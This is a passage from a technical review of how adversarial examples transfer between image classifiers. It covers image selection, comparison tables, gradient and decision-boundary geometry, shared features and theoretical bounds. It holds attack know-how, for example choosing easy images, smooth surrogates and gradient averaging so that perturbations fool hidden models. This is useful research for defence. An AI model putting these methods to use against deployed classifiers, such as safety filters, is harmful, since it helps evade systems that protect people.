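A high Q means the network was already close to choosing another label. PGD examples made on AlexNet fooled SqueezeNet 47.8% of the time overall. With everything else in the test unchanged, the rate was 5.6% for the tenth of pictures with the lowest Q and 94.0% for the tenth with the highest.

An attacker can calculate Q on a surrogate before making any adversarial example, so picking promising images this way takes little computation. The choice of images also affects the transfer rates that researchers report. Many studies draw 1,000 images at random. Across 10,000 such draws, the measured rate for AlexNet and SqueezeNet ranged from 41.2% to 54.8%, though a typical draw would land within about 3 percentage points of the average. Random selection therefore adds modest error in a study of this size, but deliberately choosing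 easy or hard images can produce almost any result.

Random noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit of 38/255, was enough to alter at least one network's prediction for about half of the images. These images accounted for a disproportionate share of the successful transfers.

Across all 42 pairs of surrogate and target, the paper's totals work out to average success rates of 22% for PGD, 14% for C&W and 67% for MI-FGSM. These rates overstate how well the attacks would work against a hidden model, because the researchers checked the other networks after every step of the attack and recorded a success if an example had worked at any point. Someone attacking a hidden model would have to decide when to stop without seeing its answers.

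Many of the successful examples also led to a label very close to the true one, such as another breed of brown dog. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many such similar pairs, and an untargeted attack counts as a success if the model confuses one with the other. The researchers ask whether this kind of error should carry the same weight as a self-driving car failing to identify a person or a vehicle. It would be of little use to most attackers. For example, someone who wants a filter to miss a picture of a rifle gains nothing if the filter labels it as a similar type of rifle. Success rates on ImageNet therefore tend to overstate the practical danger of untargeted transfer. Liu and colleagues' targeted test, which uses deliberately distant labels, understates the danger from attackers who would accept any of several errors.

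### Comparing the figures

The table collects results for networks without special defences. Earlier sections describe the tests by Levy and colleagues and the 2026 tests by Fenaux and colleagues and by Mamede and colleagues.

| Source | Images | Surrogate and target | Attack | Limit on the change | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | C&W | About 4/255 | Accuracy 84.4%, down from 95.6% |
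| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | I-FGSM | About 4/255 | Accuracy 45.8%, down from 95.6% |
| Levy and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | PGD | 4/255 | 35.5% success |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | 20 pairs | Optimiser, small steps | None; RMSD about 1.3 | Accuracy 92%, down from 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | 20 pairs | Optimiser, large steps | None; RMSD about 23 | Accuracy 20%, down from 100% |
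| Lindqvist | ImageNet | VGG-19 to Inception v3 | C&W | None; largest change about 2/255 on average | 6% success |
| Petrov and Hospedales | ImageNet | VGG-19 to all networks, itself included | C&W, high confidence | 10/255 | 48% success |
| *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* | ImageNet | 42 pairs, some with transformers | PGD | 38/255 | 22% success |
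| *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* | ImageNet | 42 pairs, some with transformers | MI-FGSM | 38/255 | 67% success |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | Many pairs | Average of nine attacks | 4/255 | Error up 33.3 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Many pairs | Average of nine attacks | 8/255 | Error up 71.4 points |
| Mamede and colleagues | Faces | Pairs among 60 detectors | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 7.2% success |

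Rows from the same source are safe to compare because they differ only in the attack or the distortion. The exception is Fenaux and colleagues, who changed both the images and the budget. Most comparisons between sources are not safe. Liu and colleagues averaged their distortions over all pixels, while a budget such as 8/255 limits the change to each pixel. Lindqvist's 6% excludes examples that failed on the surrogate, and Petrov and Hospedales' 48% includes the surrogate's own errors. The 22% and 67% depend on checking the target at every step. The table omits Su and colleagues because they published their transfer rates as heat maps and used budgets far above the others.

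The third row and the first row from Fenaux and colleagues are the most comparable. Both are for ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and in both, roughly a third of images fooled an ordinary target. The agreement is partly luck, because one figure is for a single pair of networks under PGD, while the other is an average over many pairs and nine attacks, some of them designed to transfer.

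The newer results show no clear trend in transfer rates. Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure is among the highest in the table, and Mamede and colleagues' figure for face detectors is among the lowest, although both used a budget of 8/255. The detectors classify images only as genuine or manipulated, so an attack cannot succeed by moving an image into one of several similar classes. They were also trained on different sets of manipulated images, so they may have less in common than networks trained on the same photographs.

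## Why transfer fails: gradients, loss surfaces and decision boundaries

Geometry explains much of why an attack that works on one network fails on another. A gradient attack searches for a short path across the surrogate's decision boundary, but the target's boundary may be much farther away in that direction.

### Two linear classifiers

Suppose two linear classifiers each take 10,000 inputs, scaled from 0 to 1. Each classifier multiplies every input by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. It is correct if the score is above zero. Their weights have the same sign on 55% of the inputs. Both classifiers give a certain image a score of 0.6, so both are correct.

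The attacker has the surrogate's weights, w_S, but not the target's, w_T. An FGSM step moves each input by ε against the sign of the surrogate's weight. All 10,000 moves lower the surrogate's score, which falls by

ε · 0.01 · 10,000 = 100ε

On the target, 5,500 moves lower the score and 4,500 raise it, so it falls by

ε · 0.01 · (5,500 − 4,500) = 10ε

With a budget of 8/255, the surrogate's score falls by 3.14, to −2.54, and the target's falls by 0.31, to 0.29, so only the surrogate makes a mistake.

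The ratio between the two drops is the cosine similarity of the weights, which are also the gradients of the scores:

cos θ = (w_S · w_T) / (‖w_S‖ ‖w_T‖) = (5,500 − 4,500) / 10,000 = 0.1

The target's drop is therefore the surrogate's drop times cos θ. This is exact because all the weights here have the same size. If their sizes vary, it still holds for an attack that limits the total squared change and moves along the gradient itself, as long as w_S and w_T have the same length.

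The surrogate misclassifies the input once ε reaches 0.006 (about 1.5/255), and the target does so once ε reaches 0.06 (about 15.3/255). An ε of 16/255 therefore fools both classifiers, while 8/255 fools only the surrogate. If the target's margin were 0.3 instead of 0.6, 8/255 would fool it too, which fits the earlier finding that images close to another label transfer far more often.

If the gradient signs of two classifiers were random, they would almost always agree on between 49% and 51% of 10,000 coordinates, so 55% agreement is unlikely to be chance. Even weak alignment can therefore reflect something the two classifiers have in common, and an attacker can exploit it if the allowed perturbation is large enough.

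### The angle between real gradients

Liu and colleagues measured the same cosine between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks, averaged over their test images. The average was 0.03 to 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and a ResNet. They describe the gradients as almost orthogonal, or nearly at right angles.

These cosines are small but probably not due to chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative, and averaging over many images should bring the mean closer to zero. Real gradients are stronger at some pixels than at others, so chance agreement on one image could be somewhat higher.

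If real networks behaved like the two linear classifiers, a cosine of 0.02 would mean that fooling the target takes 50 times as much distortion as fooling the surrogate. Transfer often takes less than that. Liu and colleagues started from a level of distortion that already fooled the surrogate every time, and increasing it about 18-fold fooled the other networks 80% of the time. Noise alone would have caused some of those errors.

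Small models can show an even larger mismatch between gradient alignment and transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks. Between convolutional networks of the same size but with different random starts, the average cosine between gradients was −0.08. In the linear picture, an attack on one network would therefore slightly help the other network resist it. Yet half the attacks transferred at a fixed perturbation budget, and 29% did when the perturbation was only just large enough to fool the surrogate.

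The cosine is therefore an incomplete measure of what two networks share. It measures agreement over the whole image, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that robust networks hardly respond to many of the pixels. It also describes only the area right around the clean image, while an attack moves some distance away.

### Maps of the decision boundaries

To see what happens further out, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped how each network classified altered versions of it. They moved the picture in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient (δ₁) and the other random but at right angles to it (δ₂). Each point (u, v) on the map is the image

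x + u·δ₁ + v·δ₂

All five networks classified the picture correctly only in a central area, and the edges of these areas lined up well. The areas were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so that gradient helped locate the other networks' boundaries even though it was almost at right angles to their own gradients. The three ResNets also made the same first mistake along VGG-16's gradient, labelling the fish an orange, but far from the original picture their labels differed.

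The maps show that a gradient quickly becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Moving against VGG-16's gradient should make the correct label more probable, but it also led to an error much sooner than moving in the random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the distortion grows.

VGG-16's central area also had a small hole where the network gave a wrong label, and none of the other networks had a hole there. An attack that stops at the first error could easily end up in such a hole, and its example would then fail on every other network. This may be why very small perturbations transfer so badly.

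Each map contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. A one-step attack moves along a single line, so it has little chance of reaching a label chosen in advance, on the surrogate or on any other network. Liu and colleagues drew another map using a direction computed from four networks together to reach a chosen label. The areas with that label lined up well across the four networks. ResNet-101, which was not one of the four, had a much smaller area with that label.

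These maps all start from one photograph and show only two of its many thousands of dimensions, so they illustrate how transfer can happen but not how often it does.

### Three measures of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the linear picture into measurements for other kinds of model. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is approximately

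ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

An attacker who can make a total change of length ε, and who has only the surrogate's loss ℓ̂, does best to move along the surrogate's gradient:

δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε · S · R

Here S = ‖∇ℓ‖ is the size of the target's gradient, and R is the cosine between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker with the target's weights has R = 1, so under this approximation R is the share of the white-box effect that remains when the attacker uses the surrogate.

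The third measure, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. A high V means the loss surface depends heavily on which examples were in the training set, so the attack may exploit a feature that the target lacks.

The researchers tested these measures on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several learning algorithms, each with weak and strong regularisation. Regularisation is a penalty during training that favours simpler, smoother functions. The attacks could change an image by a limited total (L2) distance. At a distance of 2, these were the average error rates that attacks on each surrogate caused across all the targets:

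| Surrogate | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

For every algorithm, the smoother version was the better surrogate. The attacker also did not need much data, since the strongly regularised neural network still caused an average error rate of 58% when trained on a fifth of the training images.

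Gradient alignment predicted transfer well. Across pairs of models, it correlated with the ratio of transfer-attack error to white-box error at 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android malware. For digits, attacks from surrogates with a higher V also transferred worse. Targets with larger gradients had higher error rates, but only among models trained with the same algorithm. One of the logistic models had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.

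That exception is unsurprising, because rescaling a classifier's logits changes its gradients without moving its decision boundary. An attack depends on how steeply the score falls relative to how far it has to fall.

Random forests show why that distance matters. A decision tree has no useful gradient, yet attacks computed on other models often fooled the forests even with very small changes. One tree's prediction depended on whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and an attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Many of the trees' thresholds are this close to ordinary pixel values, so an attack that slightly changes almost every pixel is likely to cross some of them. This probably also explains why forests were so vulnerable in Katzir and Elovici's tests. On malware, where the attack changed only a few features, forests were much more robust.

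The digit networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units, and the gradient alignment between them was 0.65 to 0.80. The gradient cosines between Liu and colleagues' much larger ImageNet networks were 0.01 to 0.04. Experiments on digits can therefore make transfer look much easier than it is between large networks.

It is also unclear whether the advice to choose a smooth surrogate holds among models trained to resist attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between how robust such a surrogate is and how well its adversarial examples transfer, but their ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link.

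### Why transfer from A to B differs from B to A

Transfer between two models is often stronger in one direction, which the cosine between their gradients can't show because it is symmetric. Liu and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.01 between GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. At an RMSD of about 23, GoogLeNet correctly classified 11% of the examples made on ResNet-152, while ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of those made on GoogLeNet.

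Transfer can work better in one direction than the other partly because inputs lie closer to some models' decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues' linear support vector machines show this clearly because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. The alignment between the gradients of the weakly and strongly regularised models was about 0.33 in both directions. At a distance of 2, attacks crafted on the strongly regularised model gave the weakly regularised one an error rate of 80%, but attacks in the opposite direction caused only 11%. For one digit, a white-box attack needed a distance of 0.45 to fool the weakly regularised model and 1.7 to fool the strongly regularised one. Dividing these distances by the alignment gives about 1.4 and 5.2 for a transfer attack, so a distance of 2 is enough to fool the weakly regularised model but far too short to fool the strongly regularised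 one.

GoogLeNet, too, may simply be an easier target than ResNet-152, since random noise also caused it more errors.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that a network's loss surface is jagged at small scales, so that the gradient at one image contains a lot of detail specific to that network. An attack that follows this detail wastes much of its budget as far as other networks are concerned. Their remedy is to average the surrogate's gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the image:

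G(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(x + ξⱼ)

Each ξⱼ is a small random perturbation, and m is the number of copies. Averaging mostly cancels out details that change from one copy to the next, while keeping the broader slope. Attacks that used the averaged gradient transferred better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A simple model shows how jaggedness can make transfer lopsided. Suppose the gradients of networks A and B are

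g_A = s + n_A and g_B = s + n_B

where s is a shared slope of length 1, and n_A and n_B are private details at right angles to s and to each other. Let the squared length of n_A be 99 and that of n_B be 3, so A is much more jagged. At the clean image, the cosine between the two gradients is

1 / √(100 · 4) = 0.05

But an attack moves the image some distance, and over that distance the details specific to the target keep changing direction and largely cancel, leaving s as the target's slope. Transfer therefore depends on the cosine between s and the surrogate's gradient, which is 1/√100 = 0.1 if A is the surrogate and 1/√4 = 0.5 if B is. Jagged details in the surrogate hinder transfer much more than jagged details in the target do.

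In this model, averaging A's gradient over 33 copies with independent details would reduce the squared length of its private part from 99 to 3, making A as good a surrogate as B. The model may also explain how real networks can share many adversarial examples even when their gradients are almost at right angles.

### The distance between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the boundaries directly. Starting from a test image, they moved in a fixed direction until a model changed its answer, and recorded the distance d. For two models, the distance between their boundaries in that direction is

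|d₁ − d₂|

In the two-classifier example, the surrogate's boundary is at 0.006 and the target's at 0.06, so the gap between them is nine times the distance to the surrogate's boundary. The gap was proportionally much smaller for two neural networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In the attack direction, the average distance to the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. An attack that goes about a fifth further than needed to fool the surrogate would therefore often fool both networks.

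The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to any attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested the directions towards the nearest test image of another class and towards a random input. The models included logistic regression and a support vector machine, and for most pairs the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. The main exception was attacks computed on the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how they had built it.

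They repeated the measurement with an adversarially trained target. The gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of length 5. They concluded that this training had mostly masked the gradients and left the boundary roughly in place. Later methods of adversarial training seem to protect better, since attacks built on ordinary surrogates barely affected the defended models that Fenaux and colleagues tested.

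Carlini and Wagner estimate that people begin to notice changes to MNIST images at a length of about 3.8, yet some attacks of length 5 failed to transfer. One of Tramèr and colleagues' methods searched only the region around an image in which the surrogate is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the images, but only 17% of these fooled a second network, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack.

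### How many directions two models share

If one direction crosses the boundary, others near it usually do too. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many such directions can be at right angles to one another. They relied on the result that if each direction must have at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect, there can be at most 1/α² of them. An attacker allowed five times the minimum distortion needs only α = 1/5, and so has up to 25 directions.

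The more directions there are, the more likely it is that two models share some. In tests on MNIST, with attacks of length 5, these were the averages for each image:

| Networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

Random combinations of the directions also worked. For the fully connected pair, they fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For the convolutional pair, the figures were 80% and 63%. The two convolutional networks had much less in common than the two fully connected ones. Convolutional networks are more like modern image classifiers, although the two that Tramèr and colleagues compared were small and solved an easy task.

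An attacker can find one shared direction without a surrogate. The researchers averaged all the images of the digit 3 and, separately, all the images of the digit 7, then moved each test image a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class. The correct digit remained obvious, though some images showed a faint trace of the other one.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
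|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. An attacker who has only some labelled data can therefore substantially reduce the accuracy of simple models, whose boundaries must lie between the two averages. The convolutional network was less affected because its inner layers preserved the direction of the shift less faithfully.

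### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues used an artificial task to show that adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer between two accurate models, even if each is easy to fool. If they always did, keeping weights secret could never protect a vulnerable model from a transfer attack.

They began with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguished 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy. Over 60% of the adversarial examples for one model fooled the other. They then allowed pixel values to be negative and changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

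The product of the two pixels now reveals the digit. A quadratic model can multiply pixels together, so it learns this rule. A linear model can only add them up, and neither pixel alone reveals the digit, so it still relies on the digit's shape.

Both models remained easy to fool, but with different attacks. Changing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, while an ordinary gradient attack on the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. A model that is vulnerable to white-box attacks may therefore still resist attacks transferred from another model.

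This result gives secrecy some support in principle, but the researchers had to design the task to produce it, and they left open whether any real data behaves this way. An attacker who guessed both rules could also combine the two perturbations and fool both models at once. The geometry of real networks' decision boundaries is a separate question from how much the networks rely on different features of the same pictures.

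### How an attack can overfit

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. An iterative attack can similarly overfit to its surrogate. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) makes the comparison precise. The attacker wants an image with a high average loss over all the networks that the target might be, but can only raise the average over the available surrogates. Using one surrogate is like training a model on a single example.

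The limit ε on each pixel's change makes this worse. The first steps of an attack tend to move many pixels up or down by the full ε. After that, the attack can raise the surrogate's loss further mainly by reversing some of those moves. If a pixel has a weak effect that many networks share and a stronger, opposite effect that only the surrogate has, the attack will move it in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, which lowers the target's.

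*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) observed this in models that classify video with sound. I-FGSM examples transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Adding momentum improved transfer, but it still declined after enough steps.

Demontis and colleagues describe a related problem. A surrogate with a jagged loss surface has many local peaks, and an attack may stop at one close to the clean image. If that peak results from the surrogate's particular training sample, even a second model of the same type may not have it. A smoother surrogate has fewer peaks, so the attack has to move further from the clean image and tends to make larger, more visible changes.

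This explains why one-step FGSM sometimes transfers better than I-FGSM. In other tests I-FGSM transferred better, presumably because the extra steps helped more than they harmed. The best number of steps for transfer probably depends on the perturbation budget and on how jagged the surrogate's loss surface is.

Overfitting to the surrogate is a different problem from stopping just past its decision boundary, as a basic C&W attack does. An overfitted example may already be far past that boundary and have a very high loss on the surrogate, so pushing it further in the same way would do little to help it transfer.

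### What theory can guarantee

Several papers have tried to turn these observations into limits on how often attacks can transfer. *TRS* (2021) proved that transfer is low between two models whose losses are smooth and whose gradients are dissimilar, and both conditions matter. When the researchers used this theory to train sets of dissimilar models, penalising large gradients both at the training images and in the region around them worked better than penalising them only at the images.

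*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) starts from the same result. It assumes that no gradient is longer than B and that a gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. The limit on transfer then applies only if

ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε² > 0

where ℓ_min is a minimum value of the loss, ε is the total distance the attack may move, and S̄ is the similarity of the two models' gradients. The expression in large brackets is 2 when the gradients are identical and about 1.71 when they are at right angles. If the last term is negligible, gradients at right angles therefore extend the guarantee to a budget only about 17% larger than identical gradients would. For jagged networks β is large, so the last term can rule out all but very small attacks. The theorem is thus of limited use to the owner of an ordinary image classifier, even one whose gradients have almost nothing in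 common with those of public models.

*DRIFT* (2025) makes similar assumptions about smoothness and gradient size but uses the squared cosine, which discards the cosine's sign. Cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both count as 0.25, although a small step along the surrogate's loss gradient would raise the target's loss in the first case and lower it in the second.

Other results compare the surrogate's and target's losses instead of their gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses three quantities: the loss on the surrogate, how much that loss changes near the adversarial example, and the largest difference between the surrogate's and target's losses in the same area. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the gap in loss using the difference between the populations of surrogates and possible targets. These theorems justify looking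 for examples that still work after small changes. But an attacker without the target's weights can't calculate the difference between the models, which largely determines whether the attack will succeed.

A guarantee in the attacker's favour also exists. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) considers targeted attacks on a range of targets that are all fairly close to an ideal classifier. If the ideal classifier prefers the attacker's label by a margin γ, and the targets differ from it by at most κ on average, the share of targets that give the attacker's label is at least

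1 − 2κ/γ²

When γ = 0.5, the guaranteed share is 60% at κ = 0.05, and there is no guarantee if κ is above 0.125. The assumption about the ideal classifier is strong because it requires the altered picture to contain real evidence for the attacker's label. A change too faint for people to see would normally not meet that requirement.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) relates transfer to the distance between two models' weights and the difference between their training data. In federated learning, participants train copies of one model on their own data, so their weights can be compared directly. Attack success fell sharply as the weights moved apart, and it also fell as the mix of classes in the training data diverged.

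The distance between weights means much less for networks trained separately, and for a ResNet and a DenseNet it isn't even defined. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a simple example of two networks that differ inside but behave identically. The first turns an image x into a list of features φ(x) and computes the output w · φ(x). The second transforms the features by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and compensates in its final weights:

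(wQ) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If two networks give the same output for every image, any change to the pixels that fools one also fools the other, however much their internal features and weights differ. An attack that alters the internal features directly would usually not transfer, because the same alteration has a different effect in each network. An attacker who can only submit images has no access to those features, so a copy of the target's behaviour is as useful to them as its weights.

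## Why transfer fails: differences in what networks learn

A gradient shows how strongly a network reacts to each pixel, but not which pattern in the picture causes the reaction. Two accurate networks can rely on different patterns, which researchers call features. A perturbation that alters a feature both networks use is likely to fool both, while one that alters a feature only the surrogate uses will probably fool only the surrogate. Several groups explain transfer by the features two networks share.

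### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain features that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so networks learn these fragile features as readily as ears or tails. Because the features are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn many of the same ones, and attacks on those shared features transfer.

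They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some positive γ. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for dogs (y = 1) and −0.5 for cats, which makes the first average 0.5. If an attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.1, the second average is still 0.4, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3, and the feature now points to the wrong class.

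To find out whether fragile features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network that had almost nothing else to learn from. They chose a wrong label for each training image, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and stored the altered image under the wrong label. A picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels:

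| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were the only useful link between the altered pictures and real deer, so they must contain something that helps to recognise deer.

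In the random version, robust features may account for some of the accuracy. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the perturbations also contained faint traces of these features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed version is much less open to this objection. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real cats deer and lose accuracy in the test.

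Ilyas and colleagues then linked fragile features to transfer. They trained five architectures on the fixed-label pictures, whose perturbations had been computed on a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is consistent with some architectures picking up more of the ResNet's fragile features than others. However, it is only a correlation across five architectures that differ in many other ways.

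### Adversarial examples without shared features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without such features. The method attacks one ResNet-18 while trying to leave ten others unaffected. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + (1/10) · Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the attacked network, t the label the attacker wants, y the true label, and f₁ to f₁₀ the other networks, which differ from f in their random starts. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one.

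Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, counting only cases in which it gave the label t. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each class the label of the next class in the list. The tests used CIFAR-10, with a limit either on each pixel (8/255) or on the total change (an L2 distance of 2.5):

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the examples: accuracy on true labels | After training on the examples: accuracy on shifted labels |
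|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples barely transferred, even to a network with the same architecture and training data. A new network trained on them also learned nothing about the true classes. It learned to recognise a cat by its visible shape and classify it as a deer, because the cats in its training data were labelled as deer.

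The two papers are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and they replied that Nakkiran's results fit the trend line from their five architectures. Together, the experiments suggest that the part of an ordinary PGD perturbation that exploits features of the data transfers to other networks, while the part that exploits quirks of one network does not.

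The 0.8% figure probably understates how well a perturbation based only on quirks would transfer. The second term in Nakkiran's formula favors perturbations that increase the ten other networks' confidence in the true label, so the perturbation may add evidence for the true class as well as leave out evidence for the wrong one.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule separates them even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white differ by 2. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by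 fitting the wrong labels.

Secret weights should protect well against attacks on quirks like these, which are very hard to find without the weights. But an attacker who can find a feature that different networks share does not need the network's weights.

### How much two networks have in common

A transferred attack shows that two networks share some weakness, but not how much their features overlap. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tried to measure the overlap directly in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They took two unrelated ImageNet pictures and altered one, by at most 16/255 per pixel, until the last inner layer of a ResNet-50 responded similarly to both. They then checked whether the last inner layer of a second network also responded similarly to the two pictures, as it should if both networks detect the same features.

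The researchers did this for 9,900 pairs of pictures with each of several ResNet-50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the two pictures in the second network. The slightly robust ResNet was trained on perturbations with an L2 distance of up to 0.1, and the very robust one on perturbations of up to 5.

| Second network | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Slightly robust ResNet-50 | Very robust ResNet-50 |
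|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Inception v3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks do not necessarily share many features, and that attacks between them may work through a few very vulnerable features. They single out the DenseNet as a partial exception. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because some networks may represent unrelated pictures more similarly than others do. In every row, the slightly robust ResNet had the most in common with the second network.

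One proposed explanation is that a very robust network ignores many of the features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it don't change those features. A little adversarial training would remove only the most fragile features, which may be the least widely shared. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a related reason why slightly robust networks overlap with ordinary ones: fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

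Targeted attacks on ordinary convolutional networks also transferred best from slightly robust surrogates, so the overlap and the transfer rate rose and fell together. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made architectures, because only the surrogate's training changed. But adversarial training can also smooth a network's loss surface, which might improve transfer even if the features stayed the same.

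Two networks can learn the same feature but use it differently. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found that most adversarial examples that fooled the target made it give the same wrong label as the surrogate, but a substantial minority made it give a different wrong label. For example, one network might treat a certain texture as a sign of a frog and another might treat it as a sign of a deer. Adding the texture to an image would then fool both, but a targeted attack aiming for the label "frog" would succeed only on the first. This would help to explain why targeted attacks transfer so much less often than untargeted ones.

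The three image sets that Waseda and colleagues used have only ten classes each, so two networks that picked wrong labels at random would agree one time in nine. Liu and colleagues' similar finding on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Architecture and training method

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han et al., 2022) compares 69 ImageNet networks to find which differences between them most affect transfer. For each pair, it measures how often PGD attacks on each network, with a budget of 8/255, fool the other, using only images that both classify correctly. The pair's similarity score is the natural logarithm of the average of the two percentages, so a pair whose attacks always transferred would score log 100, or about 4.6.

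They also compared networks that had the same architecture but different training. The percentages below convert their average scores back into typical success rates:

| What differed between the networks | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or the use of labels | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

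The average score across the 69 different architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. A plain attack that fools a retrained copy about two times in three therefore typically fools a network of another design about one time in seven. Changing only the training method accounts for much of that drop.

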